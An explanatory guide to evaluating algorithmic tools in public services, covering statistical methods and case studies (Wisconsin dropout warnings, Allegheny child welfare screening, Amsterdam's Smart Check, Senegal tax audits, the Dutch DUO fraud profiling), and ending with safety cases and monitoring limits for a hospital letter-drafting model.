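| Staggered rollout: sites that have started against sites still waiting | The starting order is unrelated to how outcomes would have changed | Every site's start date, and its outcomes in every period | Sites improve before their own start dates |

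### Difference-in-differences with waiting times

Suppose some benefits offices get a triage tool in January and others don't. Over the next year, the average wait falls from 8 days to 4 at the offices with the tool, and from 8 to 5 at the others.

- Change with the tool: 8 − 4 = 4 days
- Change without it: 8 − 5 = 3 days
- Estimated effect: 4 − 3 = 1 day

Most of the fall would probably have come anyway, as in the hardship office's comparison with its neighbours. The estimate assumes that both groups were on course for the same change. They don't need to start at the same level, although they happen to here.

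Figures from a year earlier can test that assumption.

| Average wait | A year before launch | Just before launch | A year after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices that got the tool | 10 days | 8 days | 4 days |
| Other offices | 9 days | 8 days | 5 days |

In the year before launch, the future adopters cut their wait by 2 days and the others by 1. If the adopters had kept improving by one day a year more than the others, their wait would have reached 4 days without the tool, and the tool's effect would be zero. An evaluator can detect this difference in trends by repeating the calculation for a period when nobody had the tool. For the year before launch, the calculation gives an apparent effect of 1 day.

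The first offices to volunteer tend to have energetic managers and good IT, so their results are often better for reasons other than the tool. Giving the tool to the worst offices first causes a similar problem, because some of them will have had an unusually bad few months and would have recovered anyway. Similar trends in both groups before the tool arrived are reassuring but not conclusive, because a new manager who arrives with the tool would not affect the earlier figures.

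### Offices that start at different times

A staggered rollout gives the evaluator several launches to study, so a single odd month distorts the estimate less. It also creates a problem that many researchers missed until a few years ago. Suppose the tool saves 2 days in an office's first six months and 4 days after that, once caseworkers have learned to use it, and nothing else changes.

| Average wait | Before | January to June | July to December |
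|---|---|---|---|
| Office A, starts in January | 8 days | 6 days | 4 days |
| Office B, starts in July | 8 days | 8 days | 6 days |

In the first half of the year, A improves by 2 days and B does not change, so comparing them correctly gives an effect of 2 days. In the second half, A and B both improve by 2 days. An evaluator who uses A as the comparison for B would conclude that the tool did nothing for B. A standard regression that pools the two comparisons gives an effect of 1 day, although the tool never saved less than 2.

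The remedy is to compare each office only with offices that haven't started yet. The last office to start then has no comparison, so the evaluator learns little about effects that take longer to appear than the rollout lasts.

### Either side of a threshold

When a system sorts people at a cut-off score of 79, someone who scores 79 is much like someone who scores 78, yet staff may treat them differently. If outcomes jump at the cut-off, the size of the jump is an estimate of how that difference in treatment affects people who score near 79. It provides little evidence about the effect on people with very high or very low scores.

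The evaluator should first plot how many people have each score. An unusually large number of cases just past the cutoff suggests that staff have been adjusting scores to get the category they want. Age, past record and anything else fixed before the score should also show no sudden jump at the cutoff.

When a system updates a score repeatedly, using each person's highest score can bias the estimate. A hospital may calculate a patient's risk every few hours, and the highest score of the stay shows whether the patient ever triggered an alert. But an early alert changes the patient's care, which changes the later scores. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) gives an example with two assessments, in which an alert that cuts the risk of a bad outcome by 4 percentage points appears to raise it by 1. The check for bunching doesn't detect this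 error, because the alerts push some later scores up and others down in equal measure, and a bigger sample doesn't remove it. The evaluator can estimate the effect correctly from each patient's first score, with an adjustment for patients who got an alert only later, provided that early and late alerts work equally well.

A threshold policy can also be a bad one even when it helps people near the cut-off. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) gives the example of a merit scholarship. Receiving it helped sixth-grade pupils near the cut-off, but pupils' responses to the threshold itself considerably lowered achievement, so awarding the scholarship this way may have been a mistake.

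### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012, when about 6,000 students were dropping out of the state's public schools each year. The system was meant to help schools step in before high school. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)* leaflet promised that it would increase schools' chances of intervening early and preventing dropout. It also said the system would identify "over 6 in 10" of the students who would eventually drop out or graduate late.

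Each student got a score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of graduating on time. The department set its threshold at 78.5 and allowed for a margin of error, which was about 3 points for most students. A student whose score plus margin was below 78.5 got a "high risk" label, and one whose margin straddled the threshold got "moderate". The high-risk label therefore usually applied to scores below about 75.5. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared students just either side of that cutoff.

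They first checked the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders. On-time graduation rates were nearly 97% for students labelled low-risk, 83% for moderate and under 70% for high. The area under the curve was 0.80, somewhat below the 0.86 predicted in an earlier paper on the system. In a typical year, 11% of students were labelled high-risk and 6% moderate. These figures suggest that roughly six in ten of the students who didn't graduate on time had been labelled moderate- or high-risk, and about half had been labelled high-risk. So the system roughly met its promised accuracy, if a moderate label counts as identifying a student.

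The ranking was less fair than the overall accuracy suggests. Among students with an actual graduation rate of 80%, white students scored around 35 and non-white students around 60. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the white students first, though both groups needed help equally.

Whether the labels helped anybody is much less clear.

| Change of label | Estimated effect on on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students near the line |
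|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

Perdomo and colleagues found no bunching of scores, and students on the two sides of each line had similar characteristics. The weakness is that few students were close enough to compare. When the researchers doubled the width of the band around the high-risk line, the estimate fell from 4.8 points to 2.4, and the true effect could still have been zero.

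Liu and colleagues summarise this study as suggesting weak or null effects, but "unknown" would be more accurate. A gain of 5 points is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, so the interval includes both no effect and large effects that any education department would welcome.

The comparison also misses any effect the scores themselves might have had, because schools could look up the scores of students on both sides of the line. A counsellor who read the scores and ignored the labels would have treated students scoring 75 and 76 alike, and the study would find no effect even if the scores had been useful. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page told schools they could use their own threshold, and in schools that did, crossing the state's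 line may not have changed anything.

Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to effectively help students labelled high-risk. They doubt that finding the right students was the main difficulty, because dropout in Wisconsin is concentrated in a few poor urban districts. Five of more than 500 schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. They built a model that used only facts about schools and districts. The 11% of students it ranked as most at risk had a graduation rate of 68%, against 61% for the group picked by a model that also used individual records. They argue that help that raised each student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points would do equally well with either group.

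That argument assumes that the help works equally well for both groups, which nobody has tested. A school-level model would also overlook struggling students in good schools. But it is cheaper, needs no individual records and points towards measures such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it would be "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

The state withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023, a few weeks after that article. In a letter to districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction described this as a pause to explore data tools that would meet the current needs of school staff, and didn't mention the study. The system had run for about eleven years. An evaluation planned in 2012 could have tested different thresholds in different districts and compared far more students.

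### Child welfare screening in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When somebody reports possible neglect, the tool uses county records to score the household from 1 to 20. Hotline call screeners use the score to help decide whether the county should investigate. *Using algorithms in child welfare* (Child Welfare Monitor, 2023) describes a later version in which a score of 17 or more generally brings a recommendation to investigate, and screeners need a supervisor's approval to override it. Investigators don't see the score.

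Allegheny County wanted decisions to become more accurate and more consistent, according to its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). It hired independent evaluators from Stanford University before the tool went live, which few public bodies do.

Since the whole county got the tool at once, the evaluators relied mainly on an interrupted time series. The basic model is:

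> outcome = starting level + trend × months + jump at launch + change in trend × months since launch

Suppose an office's average wait is 10 days when a tool arrives and has been falling by 0.1 days a month. At that rate, the wait would be 8.8 days a year later without the tool. If it is 8 days instead, the tool's estimated effect is a reduction of 0.8 days, not 2.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared the period from January 2015 to July 2016 with the period from December 2016 to May 2018. They left out the first four months of use because the county scored only some families at first. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county then took further action, or if somebody reported the child again within 60 days.

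| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated children for whom the decision was accurate | 42.9% | 46.6% |
| Children not investigated who had no new report within 60 days | 85.0% | 84.3% |
| Reported children whom the county investigated | 48.2% | 46.2% |

Accuracy for investigated children rose by less than 4 percentage points in a simple before-and-after comparison, but the time-series estimate of the jump at launch is 10.2 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 13.2). The two figures differ because accuracy was falling slowly before launch and fell faster afterwards. The published averages and trends imply that accuracy was about 50% in December 2016 and had fallen to about 43%, its average before the tool, by March 2018.

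How much of the gain was left by then depends on what accuracy would have been without the tool. If the earlier decline of 0.19 points a month had continued, it would have been about 37%, and the tool was still adding nearly 6 points. If accuracy had levelled off at its earlier average, almost none of the gain was left. The earlier decline was not statistically significant, so the data don't show which would have happened.

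It is still unclear whether the promised consistency was delivered. Differences among the 11 call screeners who handled enough reports in both periods didn't shrink significantly, but 11 people are too few to detect anything but a large change.

When the county launched the tool, it also stopped requiring a home visit for every reported household with a child aged 4 to 6 and gave call screeners a bigger part in the decisions. The evaluators therefore describe their results as the combined effects of the tool and the accompanying policies. "Further action" is also a decision by the county rather than a measure of harm, such as the injuries counted in the randomised child protection trial.

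### A second evaluation, with abuse reports as a comparison

The county replaced the first version of the tool in December 2018, partly in response to these findings (Allegheny County, 2019). In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) studied a later version, in use from October 2019. Its effect was harder to estimate because the "before" period was still 2015 and 2016, years earlier, and the pandemic began five months into the "after" period.

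They added a second comparison to deal with this. County staff must investigate every report of abuse, so the tool plays no direct part in those decisions. If outcomes changed as much after abuse reports as after neglect reports, something other than the tool was probably responsible.

| Children removed from home within 180 days | Change in percentage points | Change in proportion |
|---|---|---|
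| After an investigated neglect report (tool used) | −2.7 | −33.4% |
| After an abuse report (tool not used) | −1.5 | −33.3% |

Removals fell by a third in both groups, but by more percentage points where staff used the tool. The tool's estimated effect under difference-in-differences would therefore be a 1.2-point reduction if calculated in percentage points, and zero if calculated in proportions. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. That assumption is ambiguous when the groups start from different levels, so an evaluator has to choose between points and proportions before seeing the results. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023) cites the smaller fall after abuse reports as a sign that the tool and related changes may have helped, but this is weak support because the proportional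 falls were equal.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince were more careful and did not subtract one change from the other, because the tool might indirectly affect abuse cases too. They concluded that the tool and the surrounding changes had "modestly improved a range of outcomes". The reports that the county chose not to investigate provide better evidence of this. The share of children in those reports who were reported again within 180 days fell by 1.4 percentage points, so the county doesn't seem to have been turning away more children who needed help. But the pandemic could also have reduced new reports, since teachers saw less of their pupils.

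### Race, the critics and the county's replies

Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (May 2019) announced that the tool and accompanying policies had improved accuracy and reduced racial disparities. The evaluators, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, concluded that the effects showed no large or consistent differences between racial groups. Accuracy for investigated white children rose from 39.3% to 46.4%, while accuracy for Black children barely changed, from 47.3% to 47.5%. The gap therefore narrowed because decisions about white children improved. The evaluators estimated that the county was making accurate decisions to investigate about 24 more children a month, almost all of them white.

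The later version's results look better for Black children. Among investigated neglect reports, the share followed by removal from home fell from 8.7% to 5.0% for Black children and from 7.3% to 5.9% for white children, and the remaining difference was not significant. Some other gaps widened. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince point out that nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment in either group, so a narrower gap in investigations or removals could mean fairer treatment or more missed cases.

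Critics object to the data as well as the results. NCCPR (2019), an American group that campaigns against the needless removal of children, argues that such models confuse poverty with neglect, reproduce racial bias and raise far too many false alarms. The county replies that the score supports professional judgement rather than replacing it. It also cites an outside ethics review that found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier methods.

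Accuracy does little to answer the point about poverty. In 2019 Allegheny County described the score as predicting whether a child would later enter foster care. If the authorities are too quick to remove poor children, a tool can predict those removals very well and still be wrong about which children are in danger. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page now describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", which is a different promise and has to be tested differently, for example against hospital injury records.

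The tool is still in use, and the county has advised other places that are considering one.

### When no comparison is good enough

Sometimes the effect can't be estimated. Suppose every hardship office in the country gets the triage tool on the same Monday as a new payment system, and the average wait for urgent claims drops from 12 days to 8. No office is left without the tool to compare with, and a time series can't separate two changes that began on the same day. Comparing claims just above and below the "urgent" threshold fails too, because all the claims share one queue. In other services, the outcome may not have been recorded before launch, may be too rare, or may exist only for people the system flagged.

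The evaluator can still check whether the wait reached the promised level, regardless of how much the tool contributed, and can report the effect of the whole package. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince argue that the package's effect may be the most relevant figure, since such tools are rarely introduced without other changes. That is reasonable for a county deciding whether to keep everything it introduced, but not for one that plans to buy only the software.

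Records of what staff did can limit how much of the improvement could have come from the tool. Suppose the logs show that 27 of every 100 urgent claims were paid sooner because a caseworker opened them early, and that none was paid more than 10 days sooner. The tool then cut the average wait by at most 27 × 10 ÷ 100 = 2.7 days, so at least 1.3 days of the 4-day reduction must have come from something else.

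For cases like this, the UK government guidance recommends theory-based methods such as contribution analysis. The evaluator gathers evidence from several sources on each step of the theory of change and looks for rival explanations. At the hardship office, that would mean reading the logs, interviewing caseworkers and finding out how much time the new payment system saved on claims the tool never marked. The method doesn't produce an effect size, but the evaluator might conclude that the tool probably helped some claimants but can't account for most of the fall. If the logs showed that caseworkers never opened a marked claim early, the evaluator could rule out the promised mechanism.

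## Checking systems that pick people for investigation

When a benefits office uses a tool to choose which claims to investigate, it finds out whether those claims were wrong but not whether the others were. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also affects tax audits, fraud checks and inspections. A better comparison group doesn't solve it, because the outcome is unknown for most people in every group.

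Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit and a tool flags 500 of the claims. Investigators find serious errors in 200 of those.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and investigated | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Not flagged | ? | ? | 9,500 |

The hit rate is 40% however many wrong claims the tool missed. If 1% of the unflagged claims are wrong, the tool missed 95 and found 68% of all the wrong claims. If 10% are wrong, it missed 950 and found only 17%.

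A low rate of known problems can be just as misleading. *Hidden Tails* (2026) gives an example in which 18% of a population have a bad outcome, but officials observe only 4% of the people with that outcome and 95% of everyone else. Fewer than 1% of the people they observe have the bad outcome.

### Checking some unflagged cases at random

The remedy is to investigate a random sample of the unflagged claims as well. Suppose investigators check 400 of the 9,500 and find 12 wrong, or 3%.

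- Estimated number missed: 3% × 9,500 = 285
- Estimated total of wrong claims: 200 + 285 = 485
- Share the tool found: 200 ÷ 485 = 41%

Twelve errors allow only a rough estimate. The tool could plausibly have missed between about 160 and 490 wrong claims, which means it found roughly 30% to 55% of all wrong claims. With fewer errors, the sample may not support any conclusion. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on checking labels that AI assigns to records, describes a 400-record pilot that found four misses, too few to draw a conclusion.

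The office has to choose the sample at random. Officers often refer unflagged cases that look suspicious, but these can't represent the other unflagged cases, because officers act on things they never record. The office also can't let the tool's own score decide which cases people check. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that simple estimates can then stay wrong however many checks people make. The office can still check high-scoring cases more often if it records each case's chance of selection and weights the results to match, so that a case with a 1 in 20 chance counts as 20 cases.

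Investigators should not know which cases the tool flagged, because they may look harder at those. A finding should count as a "hit" only after it has survived any appeal.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions compares the model it uses on requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, with a randomised control sample. *Universal Credit Advances Model* reports that in 2024–25 the model was about three times more effective than the sample at identifying fraud risk. The share of fraud a model catches also depends on how many requests it flags. If a model flags 5% of requests and its hit rate is three times the average for all requests, it catches 15% of the fraud.

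Random checks burden people who have done nothing wrong, who made up 388 of the 400 people in the example. An office can reduce this burden by checking documents rather than visiting homes. The results can also be used to build algorithms for choosing whom to investigate. In *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, Lacoste and Farooq (2025) built tax-audit algorithms using data from years when Pakistan chose whom to audit completely at random.

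### What Amsterdam promised for Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening.

Amsterdam's public register entry for the model, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, promises that it would treat groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics, judge better than they do which applications need investigation, and cause fewer unnecessary investigations. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), internal documents put the benefits at €2.4 million saved each year and up to 125 people kept out of debt collection.

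According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model scored each applicant using 15 facts, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, so it faced the selective labels problem from the start. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of all beneficiaries.

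### Finding bias and reweighting the model

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

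The team ran the same test on its caseworkers, which public bodies rarely do. The caseworkers' errors were skewed in the opposite direction, towards women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people whose applications had deserved investigation, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and it did the reverse among people whose applications had not. The retrained model therefore learned a weaker link between problem applications and characteristics more common among non-Western applicants.

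On the test data, the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western nationals almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city did not try to correct the other gaps, such as the one between men and women.

### The live pilot

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, this time with real consequences. The register gives the dates as April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives them as June to August.

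The two accounts of the pilot also disagree about its design. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model at the same time. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The register entry fits the Lighthouse account better, because it describes an enforcement officer checking applications after the model had labelled them. Such a check can correct the model's mistakes, but it doesn't show what a caseworker would have flagged without the model's label.

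| Promise | Evidence before the pilot | Result in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer investigations | Forecast in internal documents | The model flagged more applications |
| Better choice of applications | 20% more accurate than caseworkers | About the same as caseworkers |
| Equal treatment by nationality | Almost no gap after reweighting | Dutch nationals wrongly flagged more often |
| Equal treatment by sex | Men wrongly flagged more often | Women wrongly flagged 22% more often |

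Lighthouse Reports also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, a group the city had not tested for.

Problem applications were far more common in the training data than in real life, so the 0.56 threshold was probably too low and caused the extra flags. The city could have raised it. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He had wanted another 12 months of testing. The city said it had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

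The register now marks Smart Check as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still says the model is better than staff at assessing applications, and gives no results from the pilot.

### What 1,600 applications could show

Whether a 22% gap between women and men could be due to chance depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women.

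| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | 95% confidence interval for women compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (10%) | 98 (12.2%) | 8% less likely to 61% more likely |
| 160 (20%) | 195 (24.4%) | 1% to 47% more likely |

Chance could easily explain the gap in the first row but is unlikely to explain the one in the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in the first row, the city would have needed about 6,400 applications, four times as many as it had. Collecting that many at the pilot's pace would have taken roughly a year, so de Koning's request for 12 months was statistically reasonable.

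The pilot could measure much more precisely how often the model flagged people, because that figure doesn't depend on any hidden outcome. But it was too small to support many conclusions about narrower groups, such as women with a migration background. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighting by nationality might leave such groups worse off. The pilot also couldn't reliably count missed cases without independent checks on unflagged applications.

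The pilot removed the city's grounds for promising that Smart Check wouldn't discriminate against women or Dutch nationals, though it didn't prove that the model did. I think losing those grounds was reason enough to stop using the model on real applicants, since the city had made equal treatment a condition of going ahead.

Stopping also meant that applications went back to being screened by caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, has criticised the decision to stop for this reason. The Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients, had objected to using an algorithm at all, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A better test would have had caseworkers and the model screen the same applications separately, with investigators checking a random sample of those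 that neither flagged.

### Tax inspectors and an algorithm in Senegal

Senegal's tax authority ran an experiment comparing an algorithm's choice of firms to audit with its inspectors' choices. Until 2017, inspectors chose all the firms. From 2018, the authority used a risk score to choose some of them. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment in detail.

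The score combined two kinds of warning sign. A discrepancy meant a firm's tax return didn't match other records, for example because customs data implied higher sales than the firm had declared. An anomaly meant a firm looked unusual compared with similar firms, perhaps because its profit margin was very low. The researchers gave discrepancies more weight and added up four years of scores. They avoided machine learning because inspectors needed to understand the score and few results from past audits had been digitised.

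Inspectors picked their firms first. The researchers then took the highest-scoring firms in each tax office, usually as many as the inspectors had picked. They also randomly picked a small share of the desk audits, which an inspector does alone from the office. The experiment therefore compared the firms each method selected, rather than randomly assigning the same firms to one method or the other.

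*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that audits chosen by the algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those chosen by inspectors, and detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. An earlier abstract of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* gave 89% instead of 47%. The 2022 paper, which used partial data, found similar evasion rates under both methods but larger sums from the inspectors' choices. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) checked the final version for the World Bank and reproduced every table and figure in the main text, which confirms the calculations but not the study's design.

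Bachas and colleagues attribute the result to inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. They estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately. The early results support the point about data, because the score was more likely than inspectors to uncover evasion at firms with outside records, such as customs data, and less likely at firms without them. Only about 28% of taxpayers had such records.

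Another possible explanation is that inspectors put less effort into cases they knew they had not chosen themselves. To separate poor choices from less thorough audits, an evaluator must keep inspectors from knowing who chose each case. But staff reluctance still matters to an authority deciding whether to adopt the score, because it would also affect the results in practice.

Officials don't always judge better than algorithms, even in the same country. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) found that an algorithm valued property for tax in Senegal better than officials did. It attributes the gap to officials' limited knowledge rather than collusion with owners.

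### Which error rates to compare

Testing a promise of equal treatment requires first choosing an error rate. Lighthouse Reports calculated four error rates for the Smart Check model before it was reweighted.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Needs outcomes for unflagged people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | No |
| Share of flagged people wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | No |
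| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% | No |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% | Yes |

The model looks harsher on Dutch applicants in the second row and on non-Dutch applicants in the other three. These figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data deserved investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants. When the underlying rates differ like this, an imperfect model can't produce equal results for both groups on every measure.

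Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, with 100 wrong claims in group A and 200 in group B. In both groups, the tool finds half the wrong claims, and half of its flags are correct.

- Group A: 50 wrongful flags among 900 honest people, or 5.6%
- Group B: 100 wrongful flags among 800 honest people, or 12.5%

Flagged people in both groups are equally likely to have made a wrong claim, but an honest person in group B is more than twice as likely to be investigated. To close that gap, the office would have to accept a difference between the groups in the hit rate or in the share of wrong claims found. A more accurate tool would reduce wrongful flags in both groups, so improving one measure doesn't always worsen another.

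Amsterdam chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. An evaluator can also calculate it from flagged cases alone. For a system that can freeze someone's payments, I would prioritize the fourth, because it measures an honest person's risk of being investigated. It requires a random sample of unflagged people from each group. Without one, an apparent difference in the underlying rates may only reflect whom officials investigated in the past.

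A promise of efficiency can conflict with equal treatment. Elzayn, Smith and Hertz found in *Measuring and mitigating racial disparities in tax audits* that selecting US tax audits to minimise the share that find nothing tends to raise the audit rate for Black taxpayers. Selecting audits to find the most unreported tax would not have this effect.

The evaluator should calculate the same measures for the old process and track people after they are flagged, through the investigation, the decision and any appeal. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) takes this approach with a public employment agency, using five years of real decisions to look for disparities at each stage of recruitment.

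### When the law limits data on ethnicity

Many public bodies don't know the ethnicity of the people they deal with, and EU data protection law restricts them from collecting it. The EU AI Act may allow an exception where the data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) warns that it is unclear how the two laws fit together.

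From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used a system to find students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while living with their parents. It scored students on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. Early estimates of bias relied on surnames. The national statistics office then supplied the share of students with a non-European migration background for each combination of the three factors, without identifying anybody. The bias turned out to be "even more pronounced than we thought", the minister wrote in a letter reported in Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

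Group totals are enough to compare how often the system flags students of different backgrounds, because everyone with the same three facts gets the same score. Suppose the system flags all 1,000 students with one combination of facts, 40% of whom have a non-European background, and none of the 1,000 with another combination, 10% of whom do. It has then flagged 400 of the 500 students with a non-European background (80%) and 600 of the other 1,500 (40%). Group totals are not enough to compare wrongful flags, because students with the same score can differ in whether they broke the rules.

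If even group totals are unavailable, an evaluator can use software to look for clusters of people with unusually high flag rates. Holstege and colleagues tried this on 214,599 students from 2014, without giving the software any data on migration background.

| Cluster | Students rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly far from parents, all at university | 3% | 10% |
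| More often in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| More often in vocational education, close to parents | 50% | 41% |

The software sorted students by the same three facts that determined their scores, so it isn't surprising that the clusters had different flag rates. The researchers could see the link with migration background only after they added the official totals. Clustering can suggest where to look, but people still have to judge whether a difference is unlawful discrimination.

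Another option is for outside investigators to write the tests and have the agency run them on its own data. Amsterdam could not legally give Lighthouse Reports its applicants' records, so the journalists wrote the code, and the city ran it and returned totals for eight demographic splits. Lighthouse Reports writes in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that it knows of no earlier arrangement like it. The journalists had to trust the city to run the tests honestly, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Citizenship was also an imperfect substitute for ethnicity, because many people with a migration background are Dutch citizens.

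None of these methods can recover outcomes that nobody recorded. Holstege and colleagues studied two years in which DUO manually reviewed only 3,179 of 298,882 students, so they compared how often groups were rated high risk, not how often the rating was wrong. After the bias came to light, the minister withdrew the risk profiles and told DUO to pick students at random, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. If DUO records what those checks find, it can estimate how common misuse is by type of education and age group, which eleven years of profiling had not shown.

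## Checking a safety case against what happened in use

Random checks, like those the Dutch minister ordered at DUO, can show how often a system or its users get something wrong. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the approval promised about harm. For a system that could injure somebody, that promise is usually in the safety case, which explains why harm should be rare and may predict how often it will occur. An evaluator can compare that prediction with what happened in use.

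### A safety case for a tool that drafts hospital letters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the common division of a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The argument depends on assumptions, which must stay true while the system is in use.

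Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft the letters that patients take home. Each letter lists the patient's medicines, and a doctor checks and signs it. The hospital sends 30,000 letters a year.

| Part | In the hospital's safety case |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Wrong medicines or doses in the letters will harm about 3 patients a year |
| Supporting claims | The tool makes such an error in 1% of drafts, and doctors correct 90% of the errors |
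| Evidence | The tool made 20 errors in a test on 2,000 past cases, and doctors found 45 of 50 errors planted in an exercise |
| Argument | 30,000 letters × 1% wrong × 10% not corrected × 10% harmful = 3 |
| Assumptions | New patients resemble those in the test, the supplier doesn't change the model, doctors check as carefully as in the exercise, and one uncorrected error in ten harms somebody |

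The hospital accepts this level of harm because letters that doctors wrote themselves used to harm about five patients a year. Lee and colleagues point out that AI safety arguments often depend on comparisons like this with a human process that nobody formally certified as safe.

Half of the hospital's argument is about doctors rather than software. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for AI in safety-critical work, has a similar example, a prediction tool for clinicians who treat type 2 diabetes. It lists the main safeguards against a wrong prediction as the clinician's own expertise, other information about the patient and a discussion with the patient. If clinicians come to rely on the tool, those safeguards weaken even though the model hasn't changed.

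### Giving each assumption a limit

The evaluator begins by listing the safety case's assumptions, including unstated ones. One way to find the unstated ones is to ask what could make harm more common without anyone changing the document. Each assumption then gets a safety indicator, a limit and an agreed response.

| Assumption | Safety indicator | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of drafts contain a wrong medicine or dose | Wrong drafts among 400 random letters a month, which a pharmacist checks | 9 in a month | Doctors write the medicine list themselves until the hospital finds the cause |
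| Doctors correct 90% of errors | Errors left in the signed versions of the same letters | 5 in three months | A pharmacist checks every list |
| Patients resemble those in the test | Share taking more than ten medicines | 15%, against 8% in the test | Test the tool on more of these patients |
| The model is the one the hospital tested | Version number stored with each letter | Any change | Repeat the test before using the new version |
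| About 3 patients a year come to harm | Incident reports and reviews of readmissions | 7 in a year | Suspend the tool and review the whole case |

The limits allow for chance. If 1% of drafts are wrong, a sample of 400 should contain about four wrong drafts, and nine or more in only about 2% of months. At five minutes a letter, checking the sample takes a pharmacist 33 hours each month. That is a substantial expense, and the business case should include it.

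The hospital then collects the data and compares them with the limits. *Beyond the Questionnaire* (Chakraborty, 2026), a concept paper on AI in UK government, recommends recording what is normal in the first weeks of live use and setting alert thresholds then. Thresholds based on those weeks work well for spotting change, but if the tool gets 3% of drafts wrong from the first day, 3% will count as normal. Limits on harm should therefore come from the safety case.

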